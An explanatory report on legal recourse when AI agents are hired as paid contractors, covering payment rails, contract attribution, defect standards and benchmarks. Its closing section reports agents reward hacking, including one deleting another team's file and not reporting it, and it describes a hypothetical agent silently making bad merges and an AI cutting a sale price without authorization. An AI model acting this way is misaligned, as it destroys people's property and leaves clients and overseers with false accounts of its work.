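# Recourse and dispute resolution when AI agents act as paid contractors

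## How AI agents are hired, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. People and firms now pay agents to write code, clean data, do research and answer customers, and some agents pay other agents to do parts of a job. Some of this work goes wrong, as with any paid work. Recourse is what the wronged party can then obtain: a refund, a redo of the work, or compensation for further loss.

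One job can involve five parties. The client is the person or firm that pays, whether it places the order itself or through its own agent. The deployer is the person or firm that offers an agent for hire and receives the payment. The agent does the work but has no legal status. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) notes that some human always holds the bank account or cryptographic keys behind it. The developer is the company that built the model the agent runs on, and it usually has no dealings with the client. The platform is the marketplace where the client and deployer meet, and it sets the rules of the job.

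One company can fill several of these roles, and some jobs have no platform. Software can also do the hiring. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of delegation: from a human to an AI agent, from one agent to another, and from an agent to a human. The last already happens a little. The freelance marketplace Upwork has released a connector that lets a client's agent post a job, find a shortlist of freelancers and draft an offer. In Semafor's *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, the company's chief executive says small numbers of agents also come to the site by themselves and try to open accounts.

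### Three ways to hire an agent

In the most familiar arrangement, copied from freelance sites, a client posts a job, agents bid, and the client picks one. Early in 2026, a client on the agent marketplace of NEAR, a blockchain project, posted *Write blog post*, a job for a researched article of 2,000 to 3,000 words about agent marketplaces. The client offered 20 NEAR (the project's own currency) and got 12 bids, and the site lists the job as completed. Payment for such a job goes to the winning agent's deployer. The client probably does not know who that is, since bidders go by handles, and the listing identifies the client only as @growth_hacker. The platform may know more about both parties than it shows, depending on what it asks for at sign-up.

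A business can instead buy an agent's services from a software vendor. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, launched agents for marketing campaigns, content and revenue work in September 2026. AI Agent Store's *AI Agents News* (2026), a trade newsletter, reports that the company is shifting toward outcome-based pricing, in which the client pays per result. Because the client pays HubSpot, it has a named company to complain to, even if it doesn't know which developer's model does the work.

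Agents can also hire other agents. On June 30, 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched OKX AI, where, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), agents post tasks, find other agents to do them and pay in stablecoins, digital currencies pegged to the dollar. Agents pay instantly for each call to a standardized service. For complex work, the payment sits in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until someone accepts or refuses the work. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* lists early sellers including CertiK, which offers security checks on crypto wallets, and CoinAnk, which sells market data by the query.

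CertiK is a known firm, but clients know many sellers on such markets only by a wallet address. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* that deploying an agent on OKX's marketplace does not require a standard OKX account. OKX gives every agent one lasting identity, on which its reputation builds up, but this reveals little about who deployed the agent. The open standards for agent commerce have the same gap, because they do not necessarily tie an agent's identity to a verified person or firm (*Tempting the Agent*, 2026).

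*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) traced payments through the escrow program of the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for jobs between agents, and found that the address that collects the money is typically not a wallet in the public agent registry. A client can therefore know an agent's name, its ratings and the exact sum it paid without knowing who received the money.

### Five kinds of dispute

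Most complaints about agents' work fall under one of these heads.

1. Nothing arrives. The client pays and the agent never answers, or stops halfway. Dead listings are common. When Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, probed 910 hosts that advertised services to agents, only 474 still replied with a working request for payment. Paying per call adds to the danger, since the seller can have the money before the client has anything.

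2. The work misses the brief. The client asked for one thing and got another, or the two sides read the brief differently. Some briefs invite this. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an order to "design a compelling logo", where success is a matter of taste.

3. The work looks finished but is not. A program runs and gives wrong totals, or a research summary reads well and rests on sources that do not exist. How late the client finds out depends on the cost of checking. A formal proof is cheap to verify; open-ended research can take nearly as much labor to verify as to do.

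4. The agent acts outside the job. It deletes files that nobody asked it to touch, or writes to the client's customers. Tomašev and colleagues single out actions of this sort (a financial trade, a deleted database, an email already sent) because nobody can take them back.

5. The client refuses to pay for good work. Now the deployer is the wronged party. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labor market for AI agents, builds the temptation into its rules: the client looks at the finished work and then chooses what to pay, anywhere from half the winning bid to the whole of it. The simulation counts anything below 95% of the bid as underpayment. On a $400 job such a client could hand over $200, and any payment under $380 would count.

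### A $400 job

Suppose a client pays $400 for an agent to clean a database of 50,000 customer records. The agent returns a tidy file, but it has wrongly merged 1,500 of the records (3%) and does not say so. The client later loses $30,000 in sales.

This work looks finished but is not, and each form of recourse does something different for the client. A refund would return at most $400. The deployer might argue that 97% of the records are fine and offer only 3% of the price, or $12.

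Redoing the work is more useful if the client kept a copy of the original database. A merge can discard information, so no one can reliably separate two customers' records using the merged file alone. Without a copy, the job starts to resemble the irreversible actions in the list above, even though the agent stayed within its task.

The largest sum at stake is compensation for the lost sales. The client lost $20 for every bad record, on a job that cost less than a cent per record. A deployer that charges $400 a job would need all the revenue from 75 jobs to cover the loss, and the client would first have to show that the merged records caused it.

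How the client hired the agent determines whom it can ask for any of this. If the client bought the cleaning from a vendor like HubSpot, it can write to the company. If it picked a bidder on a marketplace, it has the bidder's handle and whatever help the platform gives. If its own agent hired the cleaner, it may have only an address.

At $400, the job is in a price range where AI is already changing the market for human freelancers. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers said on an earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that AI was hurting client activity on contracts of $500 or less. But $400 is very large compared with other payments that agents themselves make.

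### How much of this work there is

Published figures for agents' payments vary widely. For the same 30-day period, Bloomberg reported $24 million and the data firm Allium about $3 million, according to *The honest number behind AI agent payments* by a16z crypto, an investor in the field. Most such figures are based on x402, a payment protocol that the exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent asks a server for something, the server responds with a price, and the agent signs a payment. An intermediary, called the facilitator, then records the payment on a blockchain, and each recorded payment is called a settlement.

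Many settlements are payments too small to count as hiring a contractor, such as two cents for one answer from an AI model. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) cites the analysis firm Chainalysis, which found that 87% of such payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, were for ten cents or less, and that the largest category was queries to AI models.

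Much of the payment volume does not come from purchases. Ling and colleagues examined every x402 settlement they could identify on Base in the 280 days to June 23, 2026, about 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million, and traced who had funded each wallet. In 21% of settlements, the money went in a circle, often from a wallet back to itself. In another 64%, the payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group of wallets, which could be faked demand or a payment company's internal bookkeeping. Genuine trade lies somewhere between $187,861, the amount they could show reaching a seller they could name, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not prove to be fake.

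Other counts also suggest low figures, though they have limits. Hodge excluded self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He estimated that 0.6% to 7.5% of this, or $154,000 to $1.9 million over more than a year, came from agents and the rest from ordinary scripts. He puts agents' current spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month. He admits that his test may miss real agents because it treats an address that keeps paying one fixed price as a script. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) linked $32,900 in payments on Base over 30 days to sellers in public catalogs, as of October 12. That figure is a minimum, from a method that covers about 30% of calls.

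Counts of jobs are scarcer. The tracking site behind ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* had recorded 413,569 jobs between agents on Base by late October 2026, with 1,179 suppliers and a total of about $1.0 million settled. If the two totals cover the same jobs, the average job paid roughly $2.40. Operators may well have ordered some of these jobs from themselves, given what Ling and colleagues found about payments. ASPERN also lists 17,831 escrows between agents on another blockchain, Cardano, since June 2025. The NEAR marketplace is smaller still, with 494 agents, 2,000 jobs and 12,000 NEAR in payments (6 NEAR a job) according to the brief for the blog post, though these are numbers the client wanted in a promotional article.

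None of this includes agents that businesses pay for by card or invoice, which could easily be the larger market. AI Agent Store reports that 19% of HubSpot's customers on one tier used its agents in August, but that figure doesn't show how many jobs the agents did or how much customers paid. Researchers can't count the transactions themselves because ordinary invoices aren't recorded on a public ledger.

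### Why ordinary lawsuits fit badly

A lawyer would cost the client more than the $400 it paid. Small-claims courts handle sums like that, but the $30,000 loss is over the limit of many of these courts, so the client may have to choose between a cheap procedure to recover the price and an expensive one to recover the loss. Going to court makes no sense for the two-cent purchases common on blockchains. An agent that bought ten thousand bad answers at that price would lose $200, spread across hundreds of sellers.

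Speed makes these problems harder to handle. Ling and colleagues counted settlements on Base at an average of more than five a second. Hodge observes that no human approves these payments, so there is no point at which to apply the usual safeguards, such as a confirmation step or a hold. The work can also pass through several agents before any person looks at it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings spread quickly down such a chain when each agent just passes the request on. Someone would then have to work out which agent failed.

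A judge would want to see what the client ordered and what it got, but there are few records of either. The blockchain shows two addresses, an amount and a time. The exchange that led to the payment is stored elsewhere, if anyone kept it. Newer payment standards add signed proof that a client authorized a purchase, which helps in disputes over authorization. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* explains that such proof does not establish that anyone did the work, and quotes a participant in a developers' forum: "everyone verifies the payment, nobody verifies the work."

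Finally, the client needs a defendant it can identify, in a country where a judgment can be enforced. Anyone with a cryptographic key pair can sell on an open blockchain without proving their identity, so the client may not know who deployed the agent or where they live. Even a client that learns the deployer's name may have to persuade a foreign court to enforce a judgment from its own court.

Xu overstates the case in concluding from difficulties like these that blockchain programs should take over the work of courts because agents "cannot be sued in court" and cannot be made to testify. Although an agent cannot be a defendant, a client can sue its deployer once the client knows who that is. A HubSpot customer does know, and might well sue over $30,000. A client whose agent paid an anonymous wallet would have to find the wallet's owner before suing over the same loss.

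## Who the client has a contract with

Before the client in the $400 job can claim anything, it has to know who owed it a clean database. The usual legal answer is the deployer, and the argument for it is short:

1. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe anyone work or money.
2. A contract made through software binds the person who used the software to make it.
3. The deployer used the agent to take the job.
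4. So the deployer owes the client the work.

### The rules on contracts made by software

Lawyers use "agent" for a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and can bind the principal to contracts. According to a comment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal and is a tool of whoever uses it. By that reasoning, an AI agent that accepts a job is legally its deployer's tool rather than its employee.

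The main US statute on contracts made through software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the official comments, the user of such a program is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to decide how the act would apply to them. A deployer could therefore try to argue that the rule doesn't cover today's agents.

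The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) makes that argument harder to make. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted the text in July 2024 and later published it with a guide. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that do not behave the same way every time. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action something was. If they have not, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected. Article 10 adds that using an automated system does not in itself excuse breaking a legal rule, and the guide extends this to breaking a contract.

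Under the guide, the user is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the $400 job, these factors all point to the deployer, which offered the agent for hire, gave it instructions and took the money. The developer supplied the model but chose neither the job nor the price. The guide distinguishes operating a system from using it, so a platform does not become the contractor just by running the software.

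The answer can change when the client both rents and directs the agent. Suppose a HubSpot customer uses a marketing agent that emails the customer's own buyers an offer of 50% off. With respect to those buyers, the HubSpot customer is probably the user and has made the offer. The customer may have a claim against HubSpot under their own contract, which the Model Law doesn't cover.

Platform rules can change the answer too, because Article 7 gives priority to an agreed procedure. A marketplace's rules could make whoever controls the bidding account responsible for the bid. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out standard terms for businesses that use automated contracting. The text, which is being prepared for the European Law Institute, was still a working draft in May 2026, and the Institute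 had not approved it.

This establishes only whose action it was. UNCITRAL treats liability as a separate question, so the client must still show that the 1,500 wrong merges broke the contract.

### Two chatbots that said the wrong thing

The best-known decisions so far concern chatbots and small sums. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of getting the ticket. Air Canada then refused him a refund because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

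In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 Moffatt paid for two flights and their cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct policy did not help Air Canada, because customers have no reason to check one part of a site against another.

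The case supports the idea that a business is responsible for its AI, but Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made or changed a contract. He decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. Air Canada relied on terms that it never showed the tribunal, so nobody knows whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

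A Chinese court reached the opposite result. In June 2025 a Mr. Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the app repeated that its answer was right. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay* quotes the app as then saying "I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" if the content was wrong. The app also advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the judgment to December 2025, and neither side appealed.

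The legal newspaper 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) sets out why the promise did not bind the company that ran the app:

- An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model to set or communicate its own intentions.
- Neither common opinion nor trade custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
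- The company had never indicated that it would accept being bound by what the model wrote.

Liang's claim for harm also failed. The court required proof of fault, but the company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and had used standard techniques to improve accuracy. Liang also could not prove any loss.

Both decisions start from the premise that an AI is not a legal person. Rivers attributed the chatbot's statement to the airline, while the Hangzhou court concluded that the app's promise could not be attributed to anyone. The difference comes largely from what each user could reasonably rely on. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to someone about to buy a ticket. The app Liang used had no connection with the university, and it made up the offer of compensation during an argument.

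A hired agent taking a job is closer to the Air Canada case. Its deployer advertises it for that work, lets it accept orders and keeps the payment. Together, these come close to the indication of consent that the Hangzhou court could not find. In 人民日报海外版's *AI客服“转人工”难？* (2026), the Chinese lawyer Liao Huaixue similarly says that users may reasonably rely on an AI if a company puts it at its official service entrance, lets it do things like confirm orders, and gives no clear warning. But the client would be in Liang's position if the cleaning agent remarked in passing that it would pay $1,000 for every wrong record.

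In August 2026 the China Consumers' Association described companies whose AI customer service had made clear promises about fees, discounts or after-sales terms. According to 法治日报's *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026), customers relied on these promises when they bought, and the companies then refused to honor them on the grounds that an AI's answers "did not represent the company's position". Wu Yansong, who helped draft China's new national standard on AI customer service, rejects that excuse in 人民日报客户端's *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (2026).

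The standard, in force since September 1, 2026, is voluntary, though courts may consult it. It lets an AI explain the rules on refunds, compensation and contract changes, but leaves final confirmation to staff or a set procedure. This might hurt some customers, because relying on an AI's unconfirmed promise looks less reasonable once confirmation is the norm.

The client has good reason to prefer a claim in contract. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that guidance issued by the country's Supreme People's Court in September 2026 made ordinary fault the default basis of liability for harm involving AI, and placed responsibility on people and companies, never on the AI. A client in China would therefore usually have to prove that the deployer was careless, unless it has a contract and can argue that the deployer failed to deliver what it had promised.

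### When the agent accepts terms nobody authorized

Suppose the deployer told its agent to take cleaning jobs at $400 and give no guarantees. The client's order contains a clause making the contractor liable for lost sales, and the agent accepts it. If the clause is binding, the client can claim its $30,000 in lost sales under the contract.

Under Article 7, the agent's acceptance counts as the deployer's, even if the deployer did not expect it. Article 8 of the Model Law is an exception that countries may choose to adopt. It applies only if the deployer could not reasonably have expected the action and the client knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. A client that tricked the agent into accepting the clause would lose the benefit of it. A client that sent its usual terms to everyone would have a better case, although the deployer could reply that nobody would agree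 to cover a customer's lost sales for $400.

If software also handled the client's side, it is unclear what the client "knew". UNCITRAL considered guidance on this, including a suggestion that a person's state of mind might be inferred from how a system was designed and put into operation. It eventually left the matter to judges.

The law on human agents produces a similar result. A principal who gives others good reason to think its agent has authority is generally bound, even if it privately told the agent otherwise. So whether the AI is called a tool or an agent may matter less here than whether the client's reliance was reasonable.

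人民日报客户端 describes a case in China in which a Mr. Li was selling a used sound card for 1,000 yuan and let the resale platform's AI handle the listing. When a buyer haggled, the AI cut the price to 400 yuan without asking Li. He noticed only after the buyer had placed the order, and then canceled it.

Nobody seems to have taken the matter to court, and it is hard to say who would have won. The buyer had little reason to suspect that the price was unauthorized, but it is unclear whether Li or the platform was the one using the AI. Li had agreed to it and stood to gain from a sale, while the platform ran it and presumably controlled how it bargained. Some of the Model Law's factors point to Li and others to the platform, so the platform's terms would probably decide the question.

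### When the agent passes the job on

Suppose the agent hires a second agent for $40 to find the duplicate records, and the second agent makes the bad merges. In ordinary contract law, a contractor that delegates work is still responsible to the client for it. The client can therefore claim against the deployer it hired without working out which agent in the chain failed. That deployer can then try to recover its losses under its own contract with the second agent's deployer.

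This is an advantage over suing for negligence, where the client would have to trace the error. But the client still depends on the first deployer's ability to pay. Recovering the $40 from further down the chain would do little to help that deployer refund $400, let alone cover $30,000.

The outcome differs if the first agent was only a broker. Its terms might state that it finds a contractor and that the client then deals with that contractor directly. In that case the second deployer owes the work, and the first owes only a competent introduction. The client may not notice the distinction, particularly if its own agent accepted the terms. To tell which arrangement applies, the client would need to see who accepted the order and in whose name.

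A client can forbid delegation in the brief, and one sharing 50,000 customer records has an obvious reason to. The agent would then break the contract by passing the file to another agent, even if the work was perfect.

### When the deployer is only a wallet address

If the client has paid an anonymous wallet, the argument still holds but gives the client no name to sue.

Courts can sometimes act against an unnamed defendant. In 2022 a New York court let the cryptocurrency exchange LCX notify unknown hackers of its lawsuit by sending a digital token to their wallet. LCX was trying to recover about $8 million, enough to pay for lawyers and investigators. A client owed $400 would need the wallet's owner to come forward or an exchange to identify the owner at little cost.

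The Model Law does not require parties that deploy automated systems to identify themselves. UNCITRAL considered including a general duty to disclose information about these systems but left such duties to other laws. Its guide gives the identity of the deploying party as an example of what those laws might cover.

### Proposals to give the client someone to sue

One radical response is to let agents have legal obligations of their own. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. Their main aim is to prevent conflict between humans and AIs rather than to protect consumers. They model humans and AIs with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking first although both would be better off at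 peace. Enforceable contracts would let the two sides make many small trades, and the prospect of further trade would give each a reason to keep the peace. As a side effect, a client could sue the agent and collect from whatever it owned.

The main objection to making the agent a legal person is that it might own nothing. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, For, and By the People*, warn that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. A deployer could move the $400 out of the agent's account each evening and leave the client with a claim against an agent that has no money. Liang would have fared no better if the Hangzhou court had recognized his chatbot as a person, because the chatbot had no money to pay the 100,000 yuan it would have owed him.

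Defenders of legal personhood for agents can reply that companies pose the same problem and that the law handles it, for example by requiring insurance in some trades or letting creditors reach the owners behind a sham company. That is a fair answer in principle, but the protection then comes from the insurance or the owners, and a legislature can require deployers to carry insurance and hold them liable without making agents legal persons. Salib and Goldstein's case is stronger for future systems that pursue their own goals than for a data-cleaning service whose deployer collects the fee.

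A more modest idea is to legally bar an agent from trading until someone has registered as responsible for it. The client could then look up the agent and find a name and an address for legal papers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and several co-authors have argued for tying agents to people or companies that a court can reach. Chan, Hadfield and colleagues call this link "identity binding" in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

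Dishonest deployers would not register, and open blockchains would let them trade anyway. Registration also costs money and reduces privacy, which matters to someone whose agent earns a few dollars a month. But an incomplete register can still be useful. A legislature could bar unregistered deployers from suing for unpaid fees, much as many US states bar out-of-state companies from suing in their courts if they do business there without registering. Marketplaces could turn unregistered agents away, and clients could treat a missing entry as a warning.

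*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that current public registries of agents typically omit the wallet that receives the payment, so a useful register would have to list both the wallet and the deployer. Of the two proposals, registration would help the client in the $400 job more, because that client doesn't know the other party's name.

### What the client must be able to prove

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and David Fisher, who runs the legal-technology company Integra Ledger, have reduced the problem to four questions. The association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* summarizes them as who is ultimately behind an action, on whose behalf they are acting, what the parties agreed and on what terms, and what authority the agent had. The evidence the client has for answering each question depends on how it hired the cleaning agent.

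| | Software vendor | Marketplace bidder | Anonymous wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it? | The company on the invoice | The account holder, if the platform will reveal the name | Unknown without tracing |
| For whom? | Normally the vendor itself | The bidder, or someone the bidder represents | Unknown |
| On what terms? | The order and the vendor's terms | The job post, the bid and the platform's rules | The messages between the agents, if either side kept them |
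| With what authority? | The vendor's own description of the service | The listing and any limits in it | Often only the agent's own statements |

The last answer in the wallet column is particularly weak. Under the law on human agents, authority must come from something the principal said or did, so an agent cannot create it by claiming to have it. A court that applied this rule to software would want evidence from the deployer, such as a listing or a signed mandate.

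It is easier to preserve the terms of a contract than to establish that an agent had the authority to agree to them. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that McCormack and Fisher launched, attaches a verifiable record of the agreed terms to a payment. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol does not solve problems of agents' authority.

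A deployer whose client refuses to pay has to answer the same questions about the client. If the client's agent placed the order, the deployer must show whose agent it was and that the client had allowed it to spend $400. If the client paid a deposit and then stopped responding, and the deployer knows only its payment address, suing it is no easier than suing an equally anonymous contractor for bad work.

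## When work is defective, and how well anyone can tell

A client that knows whom to sue must still prove that the work broke the contract, and what it has to prove depends on what the deployer promised. If the deployer promised a result, such as a file in which every merge is correct, the client only has to show the 1,500 wrong merges. If the deployer promised only to take reasonable care, the client must also show that a careful contractor would have avoided them.

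### What the law implies

Many job posts mention no standard at all. The law then fills the gap, and it treats goods and services differently.

A merchant that sells goods promises that they are of decent quality, no matter how carefully it made or chose them. In the United States this rule comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, whose sales rules every state except Louisiana has adopted. Goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose. They must also suit the buyer's particular purpose if the seller had reason to know that purpose and that the buyer was relying on the seller's judgment.

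Someone who sells a service usually promises only reasonable care and skill, so a surgeon does not promise a cure and a lawyer does not promise to win. England sets this rule in the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, and US courts generally reach the same position through case law.

Cleaning a client's own records is a service, so the client in the $400 job would probably get only the promise of care. US courts have often treated packaged software as goods, so a client that bought a data-cleaning program and ran it itself might have a stronger claim than one that hired an agent, even if the same software made the same mistakes in both cases.

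The parties can agree to a stricter standard than the law implies. In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), a contractor designed the foundations of an offshore wind farm to an international standard that contained an error, and the foundations soon began to fail. The contract also called for a design that would last 20 years, so the UK Supreme Court held that the contractor had to bear the repair costs of €26.25 million. Similarly, a deployer whose listing guarantees 99% accuracy breaks that promise by delivering a file that is 97% correct, no matter how careful the deployer was.

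### Careful compared with whom?

Courts usually judge a contractor's care against that of an ordinary competent member of the trade. For an agent's work, a court could keep that human standard, compare the agent with similar agents, or ask only whether the work matched the written brief. No court appears to have settled which standard applies to hired agents, and the choice could decide the $400 case.

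A competent person cleaning 50,000 records would make some mistakes, so a 3% error rate does not prove carelessness. But that person would keep a copy of the original, check a sample of the merges and leave doubtful pairs for the client to decide. An agent that did none of this and then reported a clean file would fall short of that standard. The deployer could fairly say that less than a cent per record does not pay for checking every record by hand, but a backup and a sample check cost very little.

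The deployer might do better if its agent is compared with other agents. If similar agents also wrongly merge 3% of records, this one is ordinary, and the client is unlikely to have test results that show otherwise. This standard protects a whole industry if its work is uniformly poor. It also changes quickly, since an agent that was average in January may be well below average by December. It seems most useful for judging the deployer's choice of model. A deployer would have trouble defending its choice of a model known to cheat far more often than its rivals.

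If work is judged only against the brief, whether it is defective depends on the brief's wording. An agent told to "remove duplicate customers" has failed if it merges two different customers. But an agent told to "return a file in which no two rows share a name" could satisfy the order by merging every John Smith into one record.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of agents on tax work, includes a case in which the client's brief did not ask for everything she needed to know. Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not warn her, as a competent tax adviser would have, that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027.

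The human standard looks like the best default because clients buy agents' work in place of people's work, and courts already know how to apply that standard. An agent is not a legal person, so a court would examine the deployer's care, asking whether it tested the agent on this kind of data, told it to keep a backup and sampled the output. The client would struggle to prove a lack of care, since the deployer holds the instructions and the logs.

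### Writing the result into the job

Clients can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on acceptance criteria, the tests that work must pass before the client has to accept it. For the $400 job, the brief could define a duplicate (say, two records with the same email address), require a log of every merge, and let the client reject the file if a check of 100 random records finds a wrong merge.

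If the agent wrongly merged 3% of the records, a client who checked 100 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, since the chance that all 100 are fine is 0.97^100, or about 5%. At a minute per record, the check would take less than two hours. If errors were much rarer, at one bad record in a thousand, the client would need to check about 3,000 records to have the same 95% chance.

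The deployer also takes a risk under this rule. An agent that gets only one record in a thousand wrong would fail a 100-record check about 10% of the time, so a sensible deployer would ask for a second sample before the client could reject the file.

Per-result pricing goes further by making payment depend on the result. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. Under its published definition, Intercom's own software counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

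This definition leaves out whether the answer was right. A customer who gives up in frustration looks the same as one who leaves satisfied. A client could contest a charge with a transcript showing that the customer asked for a person, but a wrong answer would not be enough. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a clear but wrong answer about bereavement fares, and he bought his tickets. That conversation later cost the airline C$812, and on these terms it would probably have owed the 99-cent charge as well.

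A contract that pays for the wrong kind of result can even reward bad work. Suppose the data-cleaning deployer charged eight cents per duplicate removed and was paid $400 for removing 5,000. It would have earned $120 of that from the 1,500 wrong merges.

### How often agents' work fails

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the test closest to a client's decision, built from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Scale AI, which helped develop it, puts the median project at $200 and about 11.5 hours of a professional's time, so the $400 job would fit among them. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

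When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Newer models would probably score higher, but the best agent in July still fell short on about five projects in six.

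Those agents could also work for up to 24 hours on each project and spend up to $50 on computing, or $150 in Fable 5's case. A deployer that charges $200 for a job has good reason to spend less, and its agent may do worse as a result.

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, reports much better results. It covers 44 occupations and, by Epoch AI's count, 1,320 tasks. An expert in the field ranks two unlabeled pieces of work, one from the model and one from a human professional. In 2025 the best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For OpenAI's next model, released in July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings from a version of the test that ranks models against each other. These ratings help a client choose between models but do not show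 how often the work is good enough.

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of GDPval tasks and 6% of Remote Labor Index projects. The kind of work explains much of the gap. GDPval tasks end in documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many Remote Labor Index projects require specialist design or video software. Scores on other tests also vary widely. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the leading agent scores 75.5% on long tasks in banking, law and consulting. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% on a deliberately harder set of professional problems.

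Cleaning a customer database is closer to the spreadsheet work that agents do well, so the client has some reason to expect a good result. But an expert can prefer one spreadsheet to another without checking 50,000 rows. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also points out that the tasks in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and largely self-contained. Real clients often write vaguer briefs.

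### How often agents cheat

An agent can also take a shortcut that makes a failed job look finished, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan measures it with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Much the same happened to the client's records, where the agent also achieved a tidy result by destroying something valuable and did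 not disclose it.

Cheating rates vary widely by model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer's name is an unreliable guide, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. These rates come from set scenarios, so they don't show how often the models cheat on paid jobs. But a client that hires a bidder on a marketplace usually doesn't know which model it is getting, and the model could easily matter more than the price.

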